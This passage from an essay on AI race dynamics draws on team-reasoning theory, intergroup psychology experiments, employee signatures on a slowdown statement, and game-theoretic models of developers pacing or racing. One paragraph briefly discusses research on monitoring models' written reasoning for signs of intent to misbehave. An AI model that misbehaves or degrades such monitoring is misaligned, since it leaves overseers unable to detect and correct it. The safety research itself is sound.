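| Team reasoning (Bacharach) | Is careful | Is careful if *w* is above 1/2 | Rushes |
| Team reasoning (Sugden) | Is careful | Rushes | Rushes |

An observer could clearly identify only the self-interested developer. They could tell the others apart only in uncertain situations, and would need to know how uncertain each developer was. Gold and Sugden accept that the same behaviour can come from either kind of reasoning. Experiments have not settled the matter either. One reason, Gold explains in *Team Reasoning*, is that people who identify with a group also tend to like its other members more and to expect more cooperation from them, so it is hard to know which of these makes them cooperate.

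The best argument for team reasoning still comes from the Hi-Lo game, where altruism changes nothing and the players have no prior grounds for trust. An altruist needs to know what to expect of the other player before she can choose, whereas a team reasoner can work out the best combination herself. But this advantage is smaller than it first appears, because the team reasoner also needs to believe that the other player identifies with the group. Both theories therefore require trust, though they disagree about what a player has to trust.

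If developers already value one another's success, letting them verify that their rivals are being careful may be enough to get them to cooperate. If they don't, a self-interested developer could still exploit a rival it has verified to be careful, unless something also changes the payoffs or leads the developers to identify with each other.

### Whether people can choose to identify

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how much control people have over whether they reason as a team. Gold uses the example of shopping for fruit to describe the steps from noticing a fact to acting on it. A shopper might not notice where an orange comes from, or might notice but think it irrelevant. In the 1980s many shoppers thought it mattered whether an orange came from South Africa, and some of them acted on this. Similarly, the head of an AI company might notice that all developers have a common interest,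 decide that this is relevant to her decision, and act on it.

Bacharach holds that psychological processes carry people through these steps, and that they do not choose to identify with a group. If he is right, urging chief executives to think of themselves as a team is of little use, though people can change the circumstances that lead them to do so. Sugden holds that people make choices along the way, including whether to endorse team reasoning at all. If he is right, it makes sense to ask chief executives to think of themselves as a team, and to criticise them for refusing.

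Neither thinks that a person can work out whether to identify with a group by asking what would best achieve her goals, because she would first have to know whether those goals were her own or the group's, and that depends on whether she identifies with it. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that an individual can see that a group could achieve results she prefers to any she could achieve alone, and so has reason to act as part of it. Critics reply that Hurley judges the group by the individual's goals without explaining why those should come first.

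Following Kant, Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, believes that morality requires people to identify with a community that includes everyone. She admits that she has no argument that *rationality* requires it. A developer that thinks only about itself may therefore be making a moral mistake, but nobody has shown that it is irrational.

Someone who identifies with a group might still wonder why she should do her part. Bacharach thought this follows logically from what the group should do. If I believe that we should pass each other on the left, I must believe that I should pass you on the left. Some philosophers doubt this, because what is best for a group can be bad for a member. Gold answers that individuals have the same difficulty with their own plans. A person who decides in January to save money all year may find in June that she would rather spend it, and it is hard to explain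 using standard decision theory why her June self should do what her January self decided. A board that approves a year of extra safety testing could face the same difficulty every quarter.

### Whether a company can identify with its rivals

Team reasoning doesn't require a group to have a constitution or a lasting set of beliefs. Gold and Sugden count two strangers who push a car together as a possible team, although the pair would not be an agent by the stricter standards of philosophers such as Philip Pettit. For AI developers, the main question is whether the team's members would be the companies or the people who run them, more than whether they could form a team.

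If companies can have aims of their own, as List and Pettit argue, then a company could identify with a larger group. To do so, it would need a settled practice of judging its options by their results for the whole group and doing its part in the best combination of members' actions. OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI has this form, but it is a single, untested promise rather than a settled practice.

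It is easier to see how a chief executive could identify with people at other companies, but she already belongs to a team. When she asks in a board meeting what "we" should do, she usually means her own company. Gold and Sugden say a person can feel drawn to two points of view at once but can reason from only one at a time. Gold adds that researchers know little or nothing about which group people identify with when they belong to several.

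Even a leader who identifies with the industry may be unable to act on that identification. Bacharach recognised in a footnote that *w* is the chance that someone identifies multiplied by the chance that she then reasons as a team. For a company, *w* must also include the chance that the directors, investors and staff let her carry out her conclusion. If there were a 0.8 chance that a leader identified with the industry, but a 0.6 chance that her company would follow her, *w* would be 0.48. This is just below the threshold of 1/2, so she ought to rush, although she would probably have preferred to be careful.

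Which group the leaders identify with also matters. The average in the tables includes only the two developers' interests. Rivals who thought of themselves as a team could use the same reasoning to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Reasoning as a team would reliably serve the safety goal only if the leaders also considered the interests of the people a catastrophe would harm.

The people who reason together can be fewer than the people they are trying to help. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed in 1980 that each person should cooperate "with whoever else is co-operating" to produce the best results possible, given how those who aren't cooperating behave. If two of three developers identify with humanity as a whole and the third is certain to race, the two should look for the combination of their own actions that would be best for everyone given the third's behavior. This might be to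 slow down, or to pool their safety research and keep pace with the third.

### When several plans are equally good

Team reasoning determines what each person should do only if one combination of actions is best for the group, and developers may find several that are equally good. Suppose two developers, A and B, could slow down either by capping the computing power used in training or by limiting how much AI research they hand over to AI agents. The first plan might give A a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of 2, and the second might give A 2 and B 4. Both plans average 3, so a team reasoner who wanted the highest average would have no reason to choose one over the other.

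Sugden suggests comparing what each member gets with what she could guarantee for herself. He does not use the average, because it ignores how gains are divided. In the developers' table, each can guarantee itself 1 by rushing. Both plans give each developer more than that, so both pass the test, and the choice between them is still open.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses the same difficulty for developers who need to agree on how to prevent conflict between their AI systems. It compares them to two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. It suggests that developers may find it fairly easy to agree because they know so little about which of them each arrangement would favour. This is less reassuring for a slowdown, since each company has a good idea of how much computing power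 it has and how much it relies on AI agents. Even if the developers identified with the same group and each sincerely wanted what was best for it, they would still have to negotiate.

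## Evidence on whether rivals come to identify with a larger group

Since around 1950, psychologists have studied how often rivals come to think as one group. They have worked mostly with schoolboys and students, so their results can only suggest how AI developers might behave. The developers' own staff provide more direct evidence, through what they sign, whom they write papers with and where they go to work.

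### The Robbers Cave experiment

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team ran a summer camp for 22 boys, aged about eleven, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys didn't know the camp was an experiment. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) explains that the team picked well-adjusted boys who had never met and came from similar families, so that personal history couldn't account for any hostility.

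The staff first kept the boys in two separate groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Then they held a tournament that only one group could win. The boys soon traded insults and raided each other's cabins. The staff next tried bringing the groups together for meals, films and fireworks, but the boys used these occasions for more insults.

What worked was a series of "superordinate goals", which both groups badly wanted and neither could reach alone. The boys had to repair the camp's water supply, for example, and pull a stalled truck. By the end of camp they thought much better of each other:

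| | Rattlers after the tournament | Rattlers at the end | Eagles after the tournament | Eagles at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6% | 36% | 8% | about 25% |
| Dislikes aimed at the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 5% | 77% | 23% |

Avoiding an AI catastrophe fits Sherif's definition of a superordinate goal, since every developer wants it and none can secure it alone. But the boys in Sherif's summer camp experiment began to cooperate after their tournament was over, whereas AI developers would have to cooperate while still competing. The boys could also tell that their cooperation had worked, because the truck they were pulling moved, but developers that prevent a catastrophe may never know whether their caution was necessary.

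The boys in the Robbers Cave experiment went back to quarrelling after their first joint tasks, and the friction faded only over several more. If developers behave similarly, a single alarm such as the Hugging Face break-in would bring them together only briefly.

Cooperation also led one boy to lose his position. Mason had become the Eagles' leader during the tournament, but he preferred to keep the groups apart afterwards, and the other Eagles followed him less and less. A chief executive who owes his standing to beating rivals might have a similar reason to resist working with them.

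Sherif avoided uniting the boys against a common enemy because that would only have moved the conflict to a larger scale. For American AI developers, the obvious common enemy would be their Chinese competitors. Fear of China might help the Americans agree among themselves, but it would make the global agreement that Amodei also wants harder to reach.

Later research has damaged the experiment's reputation. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) draws on interviews with participants and staff. O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, chose athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. The staff adjusted scores to increase the rivalry and let the Eagles win because they feared the homesick boys would leave if they lost. Perry also cites Michael Billig's point that the experimenters were a third group, which had its own aims and controlled the other two.

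Sherif had already tried a similar study in 1953 and abandoned it. That time the boys spent their first days together and made friends before the staff divided them. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the boys then showed sportsmanship and helped each other. Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Perry's book on the experiments, discussed in Australian Book Review, argues that Robbers Cave was a biased attempt to confirm Sherif's hypothesis rather than test it.

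These criticisms most weaken the claim that competition by itself turns ordinary boys into enemies. The reconciliation is weak evidence too, because there was no comparison group and the boys may just have been relieved that the contest had ended. But the failed study is mildly encouraging about AI, since many people at rival developers were colleagues before they were competitors. It is less encouraging about Anthropic's founders, because they left OpenAI after a disagreement, whereas an experimenter had split up the boys.

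### Turning two groups into one

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that working together reduces hostility because people stop seeing two groups and start seeing one. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested whether changing how people see the groups is enough to reduce hostility. They had 360 undergraduates work in teams of three and then brought the teams together in pairs. They encouraged some pairs to think of themselves as a single team of six, for instance by mixing the seating and having them choose a common name. They encouraged others to think of themselves as six individuals or as the two original teams.

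Students who kept their teams favoured their own side the most. Bias was lower both among students who merged into one team, who came to like their former opponents more, and among those who thought of themselves as individuals, who came to like their former teammates less. In a second experiment, reported in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990) found that cooperating led students to see one group where they had seen two, and that this helped explain why their bias fell.

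Dovidio, Gaertner and Shnabel allow that people can see two subgroups within one larger group, which is a more realistic possibility for Anthropic and OpenAI than a merger. They also note that a common identity can come from shared goals or a shared fate, and an AI catastrophe would be a shared fate.

However, the students had belonged to their teams only briefly and had to give up almost nothing to think well of the other team. An engineer at OpenAI can admire Anthropic's researchers and still want OpenAI to release its model first.

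### Whether identification changes goals or only trust

People who identify with a group tend to contribute more to it. They may value the group's success more, or they may trust the other members to contribute. *Social identification effects in social dilemmas* (De Cremer and Van Vugt, 1999) reports three experiments designed to find out which. The experiments used situations in which each person does better by holding back, but everyone does better if all contribute.

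De Cremer and Van Vugt could test whether identifying with a group makes people trust each other more or changes what they want, because people differ in how much they care about others' results. Someone who already cares may hold back only for fear that others will take advantage, so more trust should make her contribute. A selfish person who trusts the others will just take advantage of them, so if identification makes selfish people contribute, it has probably changed what they want. In their paper, subtitled "A transformation of motives", De Cremer and Van Vugt concluded that identification does change selfish people's motives.

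*Cooperating if one's goals are collective-based* (De Cremer, van Knippenberg and colleagues, 2008) found that identifying with a group increased cooperation more among selfish people than among those who already cared about others. Participants' sense of being part of a collective, rather than their expectations of one another, statistically accounted for the effect.

This suggests that identifying with a larger group could influence even a chief executive who starts out caring only about his own company. But it would not make him trust his rivals, so he would still need evidence from outside evaluators or some other source that they are being cautious.

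The experimenters created identification in the laboratory, and it may usually arise differently elsewhere. De Dreu et al. (2023) argue that identification is more likely a consequence of cooperation within groups than a cause of it. Even if identification usually follows cooperation, it may also encourage more of it. If De Dreu et al. are right about the usual order, developers would do better to start with small joint projects than to wait until they feel like a team.

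### Direct tests of team reasoning

Other experimenters have tested whether people reason as a team, which is harder to establish than whether they care about one. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) used games in which individual reasoning leads to one choice and team reasoning to another. Most players made the team-reasoning choice, both in an experiment with lifelike stories and in one with abstract games. This is good evidence against the theory that people only pursue their own payoffs, but weaker evidence for team reasoning, because altruism and trust could have led to the same choices.

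Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments using games where the players only had to coordinate. They compared team reasoning with a rival theory, in which people guess what others would choose if they didn't think, and then respond to that guess. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival theory. They concluded from these results and the players' answers to a questionnaire that how people reason depends on the context.

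People can probably reason as a team, but they don't do it reliably even when their interests coincide. AI developers' interests often conflict, and developers are organisations, which tend to be less cooperative than individuals.

### Groups compete more than individuals do

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Groups were generally more competitive than individuals, which Wildschut and colleagues attribute to greater fear of the other side and greater greed.

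The gap between groups and individuals was wider when the conflict of interest was severe and when group members had to reach a joint decision. Both conditions apply when an AI company's board decides whether to delay a model. The gap was also wider when the players could talk freely, apparently because talking helps individuals cooperate more than it helps groups. It was narrower when the opponent reciprocated than when the opponent always cooperated. A developer may therefore get more restraint from its rivals by matching their pace than by slowing down regardless of what they do.

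Pressure from a player's own side seems to be part of the explanation. In an experiment reported in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015), 236 female students in Southampton each played one prisoner's dilemma against someone they could see and talk to by video. Some played for themselves and some for a team of three that would share its earnings. Half expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the other two people on their side of the room. The figures show how often players chose to compete:

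| | Expected to discuss the choice | Choice stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Played as individuals | 14% | 17% |
| Played for a team | 50% | 26% |

Sharing money with a team made no significant difference by itself. Players became much more competitive when they also had to answer to the team, largely because they thought their teammates wanted them to compete. The sample was narrow, and the combined effect of teams and accountability was only marginally significant in an alternative analysis. But Pinter, Insko and colleagues also found, in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, that leaders who had to answer to their groups competed more than individuals did.

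Altman and Amodei might cooperate easily as individuals but much less easily as heads of companies, where they answer to directors, investors and staff.

Discussion within a group can also make it more competitive. Morgan and Tindale (2002) asked members of three-person groups for their individual choices in a prisoner's dilemma before the group decided. Groups competed 91% of the time when two of the three members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two wanted to cooperate. An executive team could easily decide against slowing AI development even if most of its members favour slowing down.

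Trust does not fully solve this problem either. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, Insko, Kirchner and colleagues gave players a third option besides cooperating and competing. Making the opponent seem trustworthy affected how often people cooperated but had no significant effect on how often they competed. Trust may therefore reassure a developer that fears its rival, but it may not restrain one that competes out of greed.

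Accountability can also make negotiators more cooperative. Gelfand and Realo (1999) found that it did so for negotiators with collectivist values, though it made those with individualistic values more competitive. The effect depends on what leaders think their own side wants. If an AI company's staff made clear that they wanted caution, having to answer to them could make its chief executive more willing to cooperate.

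### When each subgroup sets the standard

A common identity can give rivals a new reason to disapprove of each other. Mummendey and Wenzel (1999), in *Social Discrimination and Tolerance in Intergroup Relations*, argued that people often take their own subgroup's characteristics as the standard for the larger group. They then see the other subgroup as falling short, when they might otherwise have seen it as merely different. In a later study by Mummendey, Wenzel and others, sports bikers and chopper riders disagreed about which group was more typical of bikers.

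Something similar could happen among developers that each claim to be the most responsible but disagree about, for example, open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter of July 24 from 235 companies, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe and that open ones let outside researchers find and fix faults. Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter, it said it had never advocated a ban on open models but warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

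Both sides appealed to safety. If they thought of themselves as members of one group of responsible developers, each could accuse the other of betraying the group's values, a more serious charge than having a different business strategy. Identifying more with the industry might then make them more hostile to each other.

Mummendey and Wenzel thought people would be less likely to impose their own standard if they saw the larger group as varied, or had only a vague idea of its typical member. AI developers need precise safety standards, so vagueness is a poor remedy for them. Having outsiders write the standards might help more, because no company could then treat its own practice as the definition of responsibility.

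### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement asking for the tools to slow AI development, shows how far employees of rival companies will support a common request. A copy from July 28 lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom signed anonymously.

| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
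| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not available |

The remaining 18 signatories worked at other companies, such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The staff shares come from a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, that uses LinkedIn figures for the size of each company. Google's share is probably too high, because the count seems to compare signatories from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone.

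Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which may reflect different views or just more active recruitment of signatories. Mowshowitz also notes that SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent.

About 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed. Some may have disagreed with the statement, while others may have disliked its wording or not heard of it. Since the signatories were self-selected, their views can't be taken to represent those of their colleagues. Senior staff, who have more influence over what companies do, were overrepresented among the signatories.

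Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI did not need much independence to sign, since both companies endorsed the statement and OpenAI had helped word it. But almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some probably thought signing was risky.

A much larger share of OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. They had a financial interest in his return because a sale of their shares was pending. Still, nothing comparable has happened on behalf of the industry or the public.

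### The reasons signatories gave

Seventy signatories left public comments. Twenty-two worked at Anthropic, 16 at Google, 15 at OpenAI, 14 at Meta and three at other companies. Meta's signatories were the most likely to comment; 14 of 62 did, compared with 22 of Anthropic's 533. The table gives approximate counts of the main reasons and concerns. Many comments contain more than one, and a few, such as "Think of all we love", contain none.

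| Reason or concern | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing faster than safety work or society can keep up | about 30 | Ethan Perez of Anthropic expected problems that safety teams would need more time to solve |
| Competition keeps companies or countries from slowing down | about 20 | Jon Wolverton of Google thought it pushed companies to minimise work on catastrophic risks |
| The tools should exist before anyone needs them | about 17 | Dawn Song of Meta wrote that nobody could safely invent them in a crisis |
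| Pacing could do harm or give someone too much power | about 8 | Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals would centralise control of AI |
| Development should slow down soon | about 6 | David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future |

Far more commenters wanted the option to slow down than asked for a slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

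Some comments suggest that their writers identified with more than one company. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, worried that his company was contributing to a dangerous race. His colleague Jeff Klingner thought coordination would become possible once people in different companies, and in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. This is close to Sugden's condition that team members need assurance about one another. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish this kind of common knowledge. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

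None of the 70 commenters claimed that their own employer was more responsible than its rivals. Mummendey and Wenzel's theory might lead one to expect such claims, though a joint statement is an unlikely place to make them. The commenters usually spoke for society or humanity more than for the AI industry. This is better for the safety goal, because an industry loyal only to itself could cooperate at everyone else's expense. A few had a narrower group in mind. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, for example, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

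The statement's wording may also hide disagreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". Readers could take it to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while some signatories had in mind AI systems that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate. People with such different fears could sign the same request and later disagree about when to use the tools or how long to slow down.

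Signing also cost most people very little. Jacob Coxon, who signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic, is an exception.

### Joint papers and moves between companies

Safety researchers at rival developers have written papers together for years. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is about reading the reasoning that AI models write before they answer, which can reveal intent to misbehave. Its authors include Pachocki, Mark Chen and Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. All seven also signed the July statement.

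In the paper, the researchers recommend that developers consider how their training decisions affect whether people can monitor this reasoning. Following that advice could mean giving up a training method that makes models more capable. The paper is good evidence that the researchers agree about a danger, but only weak evidence that their employers would give up such a method to avoid it.

Joint safety research can intensify the race. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The paper showed how to train an AI system by having people compare examples of its behaviour, which lets it learn goals that are hard to specify. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market. The researchers cared about safety, but their work helped to create the product that the companies now compete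 over.

Researchers also move between developers, sometimes because of safety. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. He left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic that year, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, and soon moved to Thinking Machines. These moves suggest that some researchers are more attached to their work or to the safety goal than to any company. But people also change jobs for money, colleagues or computing power, and few explain their reasons publicly.

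The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and about eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Those who move keep friends at their old company, and these friendships may soften the rivalry, as they seem to have done among the boys in 1953. But if the most cautious people gather at one company, its rivals lose the employees most likely to argue for slowing down, and the rivals' leaders would face less pressure from their staff to be cautious.

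## What competition does to caution in models and experiments

Friendly, cautious staff will not achieve much if competition puts careful employers at too great a disadvantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, began the formal study of this problem by working out how much care rival teams would take in a race to build the first powerful AI.

### Capability, safety and enmity

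Each team in their model has a level of *capability*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *m*, and chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so care slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

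A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds. The earlier developer that wanted "safe AI, built by us" has an enmity of 0.5, because it ranked a rival's success halfway between its own success and a catastrophe.

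Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. The better chance is valuable only if the team would rather win than see a rival succeed, so a team with no enmity has no reason to cut safety. The gain and the risk balance when safety equals *m*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

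The table gives the chance of disaster when *m* is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes a disaster less likely in every column. Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, except when *m* is high, meaning skill matters much more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

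More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to discourage the team behind it. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that finds out a rival is close behind becomes less careful. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leading team's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

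This is at most a limited argument for secrecy between AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. In their model, each team also chooses a safety level only once, so it can't slow down because a rival has, or speed up to punish one that hasn't.

### When two firms that want only profit would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied firms that can watch and respond to each other. They wanted to know when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government making them. Their model works as follows:

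1. At every moment each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
2. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It sets a threshold, and AI below the threshold is safe.
3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk is the same or greater the further that firm is above it.
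4. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *b*.

Two firms that start level at the threshold can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If they race instead, their profits grow faster until a disaster ends them.

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 0.5, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, with time measured in years. Suppose also that the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is constant above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of *a* − *b*, or 30% a year. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, at 15%. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), or 15 percentage points of growth. A hazard reduces the value of future profits just as slower growth would, so both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing once the hazard reaches 15% a year.

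A second cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)*a*, or 25 points of growth, but removes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The two cutoffs create three regions:

| Yearly hazard | Possible equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | Only racing | A firm does better by racing for ever than by pacing for ever, whatever its rival does |
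| 15% to 25% | Racing or pacing | Each firm paces if its rival does, and races against a rival that always races |
| Above 25% | Only pacing | A firm that is ahead gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does |

In the middle region, the firms are much like players in an assurance game, and may race even though both would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which slowing until a racing rival catches up would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, but the leader would still refuse to slow.

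In this model, greater danger makes profit-seeking firms more cautious, so the troubling cases are those in which the danger is serious but too small to deter them from racing. For example, at a hazard of 10% a year, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, and if the firms race for ten years, the chance of disaster is about 63%.

Faster safety research also makes cooperation easier, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 6% and 10%. A developer that shares its safety methods with a rival may therefore give both of them a selfish reason to pace.

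Timing also matters, because capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, while profits stop growing. With the same numbers and a hazard of 20%, two evenly matched firms would prefer pausing to racing only if safety could catch up within about seven months. Firms may therefore cooperate if they start to worry early, but not if they start a year later.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

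The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. This cooperation doesn't require goodwill, but each firm must know what the other is doing, because a firm that wrongly thought its rival was racing could start the race both feared.

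AI developers often use new models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay during which a firm's progress stays hidden and earns nothing. A firm that stops pacing can race undetected for the whole delay. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a permanent lead, because both are now racing at the same speed. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the delay is longer.

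With the same illustrative numbers, the firms can pace at a hazard of 16% only if the delay is less than about five months. At 20% they could pace with a delay of up to about two and a half years, and above 25% they could pace however long the delay. Hidden progress does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by tracking models before release. This conflicts with the finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. In the model behind that finding, each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten it into taking less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so a firm can use the same knowledge to make its own restraint depend on its rival's. For AI developers, seeing each other's progress is therefore most useful if they can also respond by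 slowing down.

### What valuing safety for its own sake changes

The firms in this model fear a disaster only because it would end their profits. The 15% cutoff can be extended to firms that also care about the people a disaster would hurt. Suppose each firm counts a further loss, worth *K* years of its profit at the time of the disaster, and discounts the future at 0.4 a year.

If current profit is 1 a year, joint pacing is worth 1/(0.4 − 0.15), or 4. Joint racing is worth (1 − *Kh*)/(0.1 + *h*), because each year of racing carries a chance *h* of losing *K* years' profit as well as all future profits. The firms prefer joint pacing when *h* exceeds 0.6/(4 + *K*).

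| Extra loss each firm counts (*K*) | Hazard at which both prefer joint pacing |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 2 years of profit | 10% |
| 8 years of profit | 5% |
| 56 years of profit | 1% |

At a hazard of 6%, two firms that counted eight years of profit would both rather pace together than race together. But the formula doesn't rule out that one of them would gain by breaking away, so pacing may not be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of society's losses.

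Valuing safety for its own sake therefore makes the most difference between 5% and 15%, where firms with *K* at 8 prefer to pace together and firms that want only profit prefer to race. Above 15% both kinds of firm prefer to pace together, so an observer who saw two developers slow down when the danger was obvious and extreme would learn little about why they valued safety. Seeing them slow down when the danger was moderate would be better evidence that they valued it for its own sake.

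It also affects how long firms will wait. At a hazard of 20%, the profit-seeking pair would pause for no more than seven months. A pair with *K* at 8 would prefer pausing together to racing together, no matter how long safety took to catch up.

All of this depends on how high the firms believe the hazard is. If one firm put it at 20% a year and the other at 3%, they could care equally about the victims and still disagree about whether to slow down.

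### How much of the danger comes from wanting to win

A developer may take too many risks because it wants to win, or because it ignores the danger it creates for others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the two causes. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field.

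In this model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Developing more capable AI sooner improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake. Because each laboratory holds a third of the industry's stake, it considers only a third of the expected loss from the risk its research adds.

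| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One adopts the slow pace of the common rule and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All want to win, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but each counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 12% |
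| A common rule that maximises their joint payoff | 0.06% | 6% |

In the 33% case, each laboratory cares as much about the danger it creates for its competitors as about the danger to itself, but it still wants to win the prize. These laboratories are much safer than ordinary racers, but more than five times as likely to cause a catastrophe as laboratories under a common rule.

The figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, so the contest's importance is partly an assumption. When he started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explained 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. Both shares are averages, because the contest's share depends on which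 cause he removed first.

In the same model, Gan found that a race between two laboratories would lead to a 53% chance of catastrophe, and a race among four or five to an 81% chance. He also found that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. But real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and Gan left out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the laboratories published.

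### An experiment with human players

People don't always behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race.

In every round both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The choices also earned money, with the first player's earnings listed first:

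| | Second player is safe | Second player is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First player is safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **First player is unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

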